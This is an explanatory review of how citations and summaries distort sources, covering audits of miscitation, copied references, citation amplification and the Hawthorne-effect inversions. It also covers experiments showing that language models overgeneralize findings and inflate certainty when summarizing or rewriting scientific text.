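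Citation errors seem to be about as common in psychology. According to Chen and colleagues, Cobb and colleagues (2024) checked 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals and found that about 19% either omitted crucial nuances or misrepresented the source entirely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cite the Good Cite* cites the same study for an estimate that one citation in ten completely mischaracterizes its source, which is close to the 8.0% rate of major errors in medicine.

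*Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025), a review of over 1,400 papers, reports a much higher figure, 44.8%. Its keywords include "common method variance", a problem that arises when researchers measure several things with the same instrument. If many papers cite the same few methodological works for the same few points, one popular misreading can produce hundreds of errors. A rate from such a literature shouldn't be applied to citations in general.

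Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to check citations to 100 heavily cited medical articles. It flagged 34% of the citations. On a labelled test set, the same method caught only 113 of 220 known errors and was right 69% of the time. The human labels were also unreliable, with a kappa of 0.31. They found that authors had miscited 98 of the 100 articles at least once, but the model checked about 29 citations per article. Even if only one citation in ten were wrong, about 95 of the articles would have at least one bad citation.

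| Source | What it covers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 medical audits, errors mostly counted per reference | 25.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 medical audits, errors counted per citing statement | 16.9% |
| *Accuracy of cited “facts”* | 15 medical audits, without secondary quotations | 14.5% |
| Cobb and colleagues | 3,347 claims in psychology journals | about 19% |
| *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* | Over 1,400 papers | 44.8% |
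| Sarol and colleagues | 2,898 citations to 100 medical articles, scored by a model | 34% |

None of these totals measures how often citations distort an author's stance. Inversions probably make up less than 8% of citations in medicine, because the major errors also include citations to irrelevant sources. The audits also don't count flattening.

### Citing a source through someone else

An auditor can spot a secondary quotation because the author names the review. Secondhand citing is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the reference list unless the author copies a mistake. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used such mistakes to estimate how many authors consult the works they cite.

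Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. One of them appeared 78 times. If *T* is the number of misprinted citations and *D* the number of distinct misprints, then *T* − *D*, or 151, repeated an error already in print. Simkin and Roychowdhury assume that these authors copied the reference from another paper and that the 45 who first made each error had consulted the original. The share who consulted the original is then

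$$R\approx\frac{D}{T}=\frac{45}{196}\approx 0.23$$

This seems to depend on a generous assumption, because the authors who made the original errors may have been copying too. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, reach the same formula without it. The average misprint spread to $n_p = (T-D)/D$ further papers, or about 3.4. Correct references should spread about as easily as misprinted ones, so each citation taken from the original should also lead to about 3.4 copies. The share taken from the original is therefore

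$$R=\frac{1}{1+n_p}=\frac{D}{T}$$

A further correction allows for copies that introduce new misprints. With *N* for all citations, it gives

$$R=\frac{D}{T}\cdot\frac{N-T}{N-D}\approx 0.22$$

This formula gives a share between 11% and 58% for twelve well-known physics papers. Simulations that account for the limited number of citations give lower values. For nine of the twelve papers, they imply that authors copied 70–90% of the references, the same range Simkin and Roychowdhury report for citations in general.

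Simkin and Roychowdhury's evidence for copying is strong, though not quite as strong as they suggest. They put the number of ways to misprint one digit of a four-digit page number at 10,000. There are only 36, since each of the four digits can be wrong in nine ways. Some identical misprints must therefore be coincidences, but coincidence can hardly explain 78 of the same one. Other repeats may come from a single author reusing an old bibliography, as Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledge.

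The inference that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper is weaker, because an author can read a paper carefully and still paste the reference from somewhere else. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that anyone who looked up the paper would probably have noticed the misprint, and that before the internet, copying a reference took almost as much effort as writing one from the original. They also define a "reader" loosely, as someone who took the reference from the paper itself or from another trusted source, such as a widely used database. By 2011 they accepted that non-reading "cannot be rigorously proved" and appealed to Occam's razor. Most importantly, a wrong page number doesn't show whether the sentence citing the paper is wrong, because authors who copy a reference may also copy an accurate description.

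Chen and colleagues compared sentences from about 50,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year and cited the same claim from the same original, but only one also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on the 1-to-5 scale of similarity to the source. They also tended to score lower when the intermediary had described the original poorly. Chen and colleagues call this the *telephone effect*.

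The drop of 0.06 is almost a quarter of the typical spread in scores, which is about 0.26 among the 13 million citations in Chen and colleagues' main dataset. The comparison doesn't establish what caused the drop. Papers that cite an intermediary may be more likely to combine several findings in a sentence, which lowers the score without any misreading. Two papers may also describe an original in the same loose way because their field uses it for the same purpose, even if neither author has seen the other's paper. Chen and colleagues couldn't observe what anyone read, so an author who relied on an intermediary without citing it would be in the wrong group.

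An experiment can avoid these problems by controlling what people read. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), paid online workers summarized 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one condition, they worked in chains, where the first worker cut an abstract of about 2,000 characters to 1,000, the next cut that summary to 500, and so on down to 64. In the control condition, every worker summarized the original abstract, whatever the target length. The summaries in the two conditions were equally short, so any difference had to come from the retelling. Each abstract had eight chains and eight control summaries at each length.

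The chains damaged conclusions most. Their summaries represented the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than control summaries of the same length. Less important details survived better. In the chains, 29% of the facts that 64-character summaries preserved in full were about the study's participants and 4% were about its conclusions, compared with 14% and 13% in the controls. In one chain, the original abstract reported that coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. This became harder to follow as the summaries shrank, and the last one contradicted the study.

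When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries made from the best text of the previous round, most kinds of facts survived at least as well as in the controls. They suggest that a clear 500-character summary may be easier to work from than an abstract full of jargon. Conclusions, however, still fared worse in the chains. Workers who did well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts when they worked from the original, but in the chains their advantage was not statistically significant, perhaps because someone earlier had already introduced the errors.

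This shows that retelling causes distortion, at least when untrained readers must shorten a text drastically. Scholars know more and don't usually have to fit a study into 64 characters, so the 25-point gap can't be used to estimate distortion in journals. The misprints show that many scholars copy references, and the experiment shows that copying from a summary can distort conclusions. No study here shows that the scholars who copied a reference were also the ones who got the source wrong.

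### Reading only part of the source

Many people suspect that authors cite papers after reading only the abstract, and Baethge and Jergas advise authors not to quote from abstracts at all. Evidence for this cause is more limited than for secondhand citing. It consists mainly of a finding by Chen and colleagues that authors represent open-access papers more faithfully than paywalled ones, by 0.024 points on the same scale after adjusting for field, year, age of the source and other factors.

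The lower scores for closed papers are consistent with paywalls leading authors to stop at the abstract, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure reading, and many authors can get closed papers through a library. Open-access papers may also differ in other ways, such as being written more clearly. The closed papers in the comparison may be unusual too, because the method requires the full text of every paper it scores.

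The self-citation results suggest that the score can reveal little about reading. Authors know their own papers well, yet their self-citations score only 0.017 points higher than other citations. Either thorough knowledge of a source makes little difference to how people cite it, or the score mostly reflects something else, such as how freely an author paraphrases. Together, the factors in the analysis explain about 5% of the variation in scores. Some have larger effects than open access. For example, scores are about 0.07 lower when the cited paper is ten years older. Authors may know classic papers mainly by reputation, or they may have less reason to describe them in detail.

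### How repeated citation strengthens a claim

A claim can gain authority through citation alone, even when few authors misstate their sources. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this in the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected all 242 papers in PubMed that addressed this belief and mapped the 675 citations among them.

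Of the ten papers that contained the key experimental data, four supported the belief and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as all four supportive ones, so hostility between laboratories doesn't explain the imbalance. One of those two went uncited in all of the laboratory's later papers on the subject.

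Review articles then spread the belief further. Greenberg counted *citation paths*, the routes a reader can follow from paper to paper. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. By 2007 there were 220,553 paths supporting the belief and 28 criticizing it. One review lay on 63% of all the paths, and four reviews from a single research group lay on 95%. Greenberg uses the term *amplification* for when support for a claim grows through citations to papers that contain no data on it.

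Path counts exaggerate the growth because a new paper that cites a well-connected review adds a path for every citation route leading from that review. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, while supportive paths increased 777-fold. The 94% figure is more meaningful, but it measures which papers authors chose to cite, not whether they described those papers correctly. In a simulation in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical work available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network.

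Some authors did misstate their sources. One study had found no beta amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three papers cited this as confirmation. Greenberg calls this *citation diversion*, which means citing a paper but changing its meaning. He marks only three such citations among the 675 on his map, but ten years later 7,848 supportive paths ran through them. He also found citations that overstated how certain a source was, which he calls *transmutation*. A paper from the 1990s suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it when stating that deposits appear before other damage. Of the 37 citations supporting claims about this timing, nine were to papers that never mentioned it.

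Greenberg studied one belief and did most of the coding himself, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers. His explanations for the pattern are inferences, and the citation map is consistent with all of them. Authors may not have known about the critical studies, since no review mentioned them. Negative results give researchers little to follow up, and a grant application is easier to write around an accepted hypothesis.

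In the best-known case of a claim spreading this way, the main error was overgeneralization. In 1980, Porter and Jick published a short letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. By 2017 it had over 600 citations. According to Chen and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the citing works mentioned the hospital setting. Others cited the letter as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe, and this impression of low risk played a part in the opioid epidemic. The omission was serious because a low risk for supervised hospital patients is weak evidence of a low risk for people who take the drugs at home for years. The letter's title, "Addiction rare in patients treated with narcotics", also left out the hospital setting, so anyone who knew only the title would not have known to mention it.

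Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's method to a much larger literature. They traced two statistics through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. For the 40% figure, about 80% of citation paths ended in a document with no supporting data. Half of those documents gave the number without a source, and the other half didn't contain it. For the 70% figure, about 60% of paths ended in such documents, again split evenly between the two kinds. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

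The earliest source that Puy and colleagues found for the 40% makes a different claim, that irrigation would need to supply an estimated 40% of the world's *grain* in the year 2000. Only one document in the network cites it, so it probably did little to spread the number. Other authors changed the meaning of the figures. One turned a share of calories into a share of food production, and several confused water withdrawn with water consumed, although much of the water withdrawn for irrigation flows back and remains available. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the figures from available data, they got ranges of 18–50% for crops, using wheat and maize, and 45–90% for water. The popular numbers fall within these ranges, but the evidence doesn't justify stating them so precisely.

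Greenberg's case shows that citation alone can turn a hypothesis into an accepted fact, but they found that claims don't always become more certain as authors repeat them. In the irrigation literature, a qualified claim became a flat one in 9% of citation paths, as when "approximately 70%" became "70%", and a flat claim became a qualified one in about 8%.

Press releases and news stories can have a similar effect outside the journals. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe a large American trial of diet in women aged 50 to 79, whose first results appeared in 2006. The trial found that eating less fat and more fruit, vegetables and grains had little effect on the incidence of certain diseases. Successive press releases and news stories dropped the caveats and the benefits the trial did find, until the prevailing message was that food had little to do with health. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues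 offer this as an anecdote. They note that it is often impossible to tell whether a journalist misread a study or repeated an error from another article, so they ran an experiment.

### Critics cited as supporters

The clearest case of human authors inverting a source's position concerns the Hawthorne effect. Letrud and Hernes chose three heavily cited articles that argued against the effect and read 613 later articles that cited them. Of these 613, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it.

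Affirming the effect doesn't in itself distort anyone's position, because an author may cite a critic and disagree. Letrud and Hernes therefore also counted the articles that cited the critique as though it supported the effect:

| Critique | Citing articles | Rejected the effect | Neutral | Affirmed the effect | Cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul (1978) | 277 | 17 | 63 | 197 | 189 (68%) |
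| Jones (1992) | 140 | 18 | 19 | 103 | 60 (43%) |
| Wickström and Bendix (2000) | 196 | 5 | 23 | 168 | 155 (79%) |
| Total | 613 | 40 | 105 | 468 | 404 (66%) |

Jones reanalysed data from the original factory experiments and found "slender or no evidence" of the Hawthorne effect. Wickström and Bendix argued that the term was too vague to be useful and that researchers should name the specific influences instead. Yet nearly four in five of the articles that cite Wickström and Bendix treat them as support for the effect.

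Most of these inversions were implicit. A typical author described a precaution against the Hawthorne effect and cited one of the critiques in brackets, which implied that the critique supported the effect. Letrud and Hernes also included a few articles that cited a critique only for a definition, so a stricter auditor might not count all 404 as inversions. But when the two researchers couldn't agree on an article's position, they classified it as neutral, which kept these cases out of the affirming group.

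The 66% is far above the 8% rate of major errors in medical audits, but the two figures measure different things. The auditors sampled ordinary citations, most of which probably concern claims that nobody disputes, while Letrud and Hernes chose articles that criticize a popular belief. Their result suggests that inversion is most likely when a source opposes something its readers already accept, but they didn't include a comparison group of articles defending the effect.

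They infer from the citing sentences that the inversions happened mainly because citing authors did not read or understand the critiques. The critiques' titles fit this explanation, since none reveals the article's conclusion. Jones's is "Was There a Hawthorne Effect?", and Wickström and Bendix's asks what the original studies "actually" showed. Someone searching for a reference on the Hawthorne effect could find either title without learning the answer. Jones's title expresses the most doubt, and his article has the lowest rate of inversion, though three articles are too few to establish a pattern.

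Letrud and Hernes give two other reasons why affirming articles outnumber rejecting ones. Readers who accept the criticism may simply stop mentioning the effect, and so never appear in the count. Researchers also have more occasion to mention the effect when planning a study than when criticizing it. These reasons help to explain why only 40 articles rejected the effect, but not why 404 presented a critic as a supporter.

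### When authors have read the paper

Carelessness may not explain all the errors. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* argues that memory can mislead even authors who want to cite correctly, in three ways. In source confusion, a person remembers a claim but attributes it to the wrong work. Gist memory preserves the general sense of a text but loses its details, so an author might remember that Pell found no benefit from homework and forget that she meant primary pupils. Repetition makes a claim seem more credible. An author who has seen a dozen papers cite Jones in support of the Hawthorne effect may come to remember his article as supporting it.

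These mechanisms would produce different errors. Gist memory should mainly cause overgeneralization and lost hedges, while source confusion should mainly cause citations of works that don't contain the claim. Repetition could produce citations that reverse a source's position when the popular account of that source is wrong. The paper concludes only that its review of published citations provides "some support" for the idea that cognitive biases cause miscitation.

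Memory can also distort an expert's account of a whole field. In the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the speaker recalls regularly citing three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two, the speaker failed to mention a fourth study, published in 2005, that had found something very different, and noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review. The speaker had collaborated with its authors and knew the results well, so not having read the study can't explain the lapse. However, this is one person's recollection, and the study was left out rather than misdescribed.

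Baethge and Jergas, drawing partly on their experience as editors, mention more mundane causes such as time pressure, misreading and revisions in which an author rewrites a sentence but leaves the old reference. A published citation rarely shows which cause led to an error. If an article overstates Pell's findings, its author may have forgotten her qualifications, read only her abstract or copied the claim from Adeyemi, and the sentence could be the same in all three cases.

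## Experiments on scope and certainty

In experiments with language models, unlike in audits of published articles, researchers supply the source text, so they know what the writer read. If the summary is broader or more certain than the text, the change happened while the model was writing, and a poor search or an unreliable intermediary can't have caused it. Researchers have run such experiments on two of the five errors, overgeneralization and certainty inflation.

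### Conclusions that become broader

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) asked ten models to summarize research from leading journals. They collected 4,900 summaries: 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full-length articles about clinical studies. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*.

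They coded a text as *generalized* if its conclusions included at least one of three kinds of claim, and as *restricted* otherwise. A *generic* describes a whole category of people or things in the present tense without a quantifier such as "many", as in "parental warmth is protective". A *present-tense* claim reports what happens instead of what happened in the study. An *action-guiding* claim recommends an action, as when a finding that patients benefited from a therapy becomes advice to offer it.

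One of the abstracts reported that among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor, such as a better diet, "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a shift from past to present tense. The summary also turned an association into a cause. That seems the more serious change, but their coding has no category for it.

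The researchers measure how far a model broadens conclusions overall by subtracting the number of generalized abstracts from the number of generalized summaries. The table gives this difference for the 100 medical abstracts, the only set on which they tested all ten models. One prompt just asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

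| Model | Tested | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | from January 2024 | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | from January 2024 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | from January 2024 | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | from January 2024 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | March 2025 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | March 2025 | 21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | March 2025 | 69 | 56 | 73 |
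| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | March 2025 | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The paper's headline range of 26–73% covers DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B. The Claude models added the fewest generalized conclusions, and none of them differed significantly from the abstracts. This is limited reassurance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because 40 of its summaries were generalized, compared with 20 of the abstracts. The paper lists ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 generalized summaries, among the models that did differ significantly, although its result does not meet the stricter threshold that Peters and Chin-Yee set for multiple comparisons.

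The percentages also understate how often a model broadened a conclusion that could be broadened. Twenty of the medical abstracts were already generalized, so only 80 could change. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of those 80, or 91%. Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 were already generalized, so only 12 could change.

For the same reason, the measure misses some real overgeneralizations. Pell's passage contains a general conclusion in the present tense, "We see no case for it below the age of eleven". A summary saying that homework is useless at every age would get the same code as her text, so it would not count as an error. The coding also ignores the direction of a conclusion, so "homework raises marks" and "homework lowers marks" are equally general. A summary that leaves out Pell's conclusion is coded as restricted, which is the better score. The study therefore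 can't show how often the models inverted or flattened a position.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the 100 full-length articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalized conclusion. The odds of containing one were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the specialists' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

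The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries were, a little over twice the experts' rate.

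The result also depends on which models were tested. Four of the six sets of article summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, and none came from Claude. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts are also an unusually demanding standard. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that writers in a university press office have more reason to exaggerate than specialists addressing other specialists.

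### Whether the present tense is an error

Much of this evidence depends on verb tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models, with eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that became generalized equals the number that moved from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, both numbers are 41 out of 200 for GPT-4 Turbo. Many of these summaries probably also dropped a quantifier or another restriction, but the totals don't show how many changed only the tense.

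Peters and Chin-Yee argue that the past tense ties a result to a particular sample, while the present tense extends it to "the here and now". That is sometimes right, since a survey taken during an election campaign may reveal little about what voters think a year later. But scientists also use the past tense because they have finished measuring. Pell writes that her pupils "did no better" with homework, and in the next sentence she draws a general conclusion about children under eleven. A summary that said "Primary pupils do no better with daily homework" would represent her fairly.

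Readers notice the difference, but to varying degrees. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate how widely scientific conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones. The drop was about half a point larger among psychologists than among laypeople, and an earlier study of lay readers had found no difference. Lay readers, who most need summaries, may therefore be the least affected by a summary's tense.

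The participants also chose the best of four wordings for a typical positive result. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the bare generic. Some disliked the past tense because it could imply that the treatment had since stopped working. Yet the most popular wording would count as generalized in the earlier study, because the claim after "suggests that" is in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee list a LLaMA 3.3 summary with this construction among their examples of errors. They accept that many of the broadened claims contained such hedges, but still consider those claims a problem because the original authors may have avoided the broader claim for lack of evidence.

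In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects more broadly that the coding measures how closely a summary follows an abstract's wording, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean. Grawitch adds that abstracts are deliberately cautious and that scientists generalize much more freely in their discussion sections.

This is a good objection to the examples in which only the tense changed, but it is much weaker when readers don't need the changes to understand the study. For example, LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The authors had concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, without an effect on body mass index. The summary left out the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and added a safety claim that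 was not in the conclusion.

Abstracts may be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. So a summary can match the abstract exactly and still state the result more firmly than the full paper does. The study tested only one model on one publisher's journals, and it measured the strength of claims, not their scope.

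### Claims that become firmer

Belem and colleagues studied certainty mostly with single sentences, because these give a model less opportunity to add or drop content. They asked five models to paraphrase each of 397 scientific findings or rewrite it as a *New York Times* journalist would. They also asked for a paraphrase or a simpler version of 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of these sentences expressed uncertainty. The tests, all run between March and May 2026, used GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. An LLM then judged whether each version was firmer or weaker than the original.

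When paraphrasing the scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty of 37.5% of them, the lowest rate, and Llama 3.3 changed 64%, the highest. When the models rewrote sentences as news, the rates ranged from 44% to 75%. In one original sentence, the influence of a medical specialty's culture and of colleagues on decisions about antibiotics "appears to be" significant. Claude Haiku wrote in its paraphrase that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them.

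Most models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. For scientific sentences, three of the five inflated it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often. For X-ray reports, four of the five inflated certainty more often, while Llama 3.3 deflated it more often.

Some of this strengthening could occur because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter. Four of the models strengthened 50–75% of the tentative sentences but weakened only 20–50% of the confident ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini strengthened about 20% of the already confident sentences.

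These models often changed the certainty of scientific claims, but usually by an amount that many readers would miss. Counting only the shifts that the judge labeled "clear" lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%, though four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. Some of the smaller shifts are probably not real, because an earlier version of the judge reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that the researchers had constructed to be equally certain.

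The instructions may also have raised the rates for science. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific sentences included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which discourages models from keeping an author's "may" or "appears to". The prompt for X-ray sentences had no such instruction, and the rate there was only 24–38%. Belem and colleagues suggest a different reason for the gap, which also fits the results. A model may have seen similar scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar wording, but it has no prior information about a particular patient's lungs.

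Shortening a text explains part of the inflation, because hedges take up words. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound firmer. But even among news rewrites within one word of the original length, Belem and colleagues found that several models inflated the certainty of about half. The kind of hedge may matter too. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese video transcripts lost many conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. Counting only formal hedges would therefore have made the summaries seem more cautious than the speakers.

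Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and found no meaningful relationship between the answers and whether the models strengthened or weakened the claims. Both research teams suspect that training on human feedback rewards confident answers, but neither tested this.

Journalists changed certainty less often than the models did. Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to news sentences about the same findings, and it detected a change in 23.9% of them, compared with 44–75% for the models. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge. The journalists were writing whole articles with their own aims and may have drawn on other parts of the paper, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to rewrite it. The sample also favours the journalists, because it includes only news sentences that people had rated as a close match to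 the finding.

The rates were lower for whole documents. The models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts or summarized each in one sentence. Certainty changed in 15–25% of the claims that the judge matched between abstract and output, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The rate was only 2–5% for complete X-ray reports, probably in part because most of their sentences describe what is plainly visible.

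If errors were independent, a rate of 20% per claim would mean that about two thirds of answers with five claims contain at least one with altered certainty. The document figures are provisional, however, because Belem and colleagues haven't validated that version of the judge. These figures also don't measure how often the models inverted or dropped a conclusion.

### Newer and larger models

Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to overgeneralize more. With the simple prompt, this holds within the Claude and LLaMA families, and among OpenAI's models until ChatGPT-4.5, which did better than GPT-4 Turbo. But they tested most of the newer models through chat websites and most of the older ones through programming interfaces, so the comparison also reflects differences in settings and hidden instructions.

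Belem and colleagues tested larger models from three of their families. The results for news rewriting were:

| Model | Certainty changed | Firmer | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
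| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The largest GPT model changed certainty about as often as the smallest, but in a different direction, weakening twice as many claims as it strengthened. In the Claude family, inflation fell from 50% to 32% as model size increased, while deflation hardly changed. Larger models may therefore exaggerate less, at least in these two families, without being much better at preserving the original certainty. The larger Claude and Gemini models were also newer, so size may not be the reason. Larger models were not consistently better at paraphrasing X-ray sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 29.1%, while GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

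Claude models were the most faithful in one study and among the least faithful in the other, but the studies used different versions and different tasks. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for a plain summary, while a request to write like a journalist encourages phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which Claude Haiku often used. A model's ranking for one kind of error and one kind of request is therefore a poor guide to its ranking for another.

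Two smaller tests involve models released after March 2025. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic as the best way to report a finding in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of the human participants. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually preferred "This study suggests", as people did. Both models were answering a question about style, and they may write differently when they summarize a paper. Grawitch tried the three original prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that the overgeneralizations "did not reliably appear". The test covered only one article, and Grawitch calls the result anecdotal.

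The newest models in any of these experiments are those that Belem and colleagues ran in the spring of 2026, so the rates shouldn't be applied to models released since then.

### Prompts and temperature

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking models for accuracy made overgeneralization worse. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one. The effect differed greatly between models. DeepSeek's summaries generalized more often than the abstracts did, by 26 percentage points with the simple prompt and 67 with the accuracy prompt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference fell from 11 points to 4.

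Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect is like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler explanation is that the prompt produced longer summaries. A text counts as generalized if it contains even one broad claim, so a longer summary is more likely to qualify, and their analysis doesn't adjust for length.

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts one after another, telling the models to preserve the meaning of the text, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the text's degree of certainty. Together, these reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1% and of altered news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation by about the same amount. The two became about equally common only after the researchers added the third.

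The instruction not to hallucinate resembles the accuracy prompt, but here it did no harm, so a vague request for accuracy doesn't always backfire. A specific one seems to work better, although Belem and colleagues never tested the certainty instruction without the other two. Removing the bias also did little for individual authors, because an author whose "may" has become "is" gains nothing if the model weakens someone else's claim. Around 40% of the rewrites were still either firmer or weaker than their sources, though some of this difference is probably noise from the judge.

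The studies disagree about whether lowering the model's *temperature* reduces distortion. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, and at higher settings it sometimes picks a less probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found 9–20% more distortion at 0 than at 1, most of it inflation.

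The studies' different tasks may explain their disagreement. At temperature 0, a model chooses the most probable wording. When it summarizes an abstract, that wording may stay close to the original, including its past tense, so the randomness added by a higher temperature mostly moves the summary away from the source. Belem and colleagues asked for new wording, either a paraphrase without the source's phrases or a sentence for a newspaper. The most probable choice may then be a stock phrase such as "the findings demonstrate", and a higher temperature will sometimes produce a hedge instead.

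No experiment has tested this explanation, and the studies also used different models and measured different errors. Peters and Chin-Yee collected only 400 of their 4,300 abstract summaries at temperature 0. There is no good reason to expect a low temperature to prevent distortion of an author's position until someone varies the temperature and measures both scope and certainty on the same texts.

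### Rewriting a rewrite

In a deep research agent, a claim may pass through several models or several calls to the same model. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model rewrite its own output up to five times, then compared every version with the original.

With scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. With X-ray reports, the errors accumulated. Between the first paraphrase and the fifth, the share of sentences made firmer grew by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models, while the share weakened hardly changed. Claude Haiku, for example, had made 20% of the sentences firmer after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, a report that there "could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) came to say that they "may be present", and finally that they "are present".

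Belem and colleagues think hedges may explain the difference between the fields. Their X-ray texts had 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences, so the models had more hedging to remove. This gap is partly due to sampling, because the researchers deliberately chose X-ray sentences that expressed doubt. The models might treat scientific texts full of tentative findings more like the X-ray reports.

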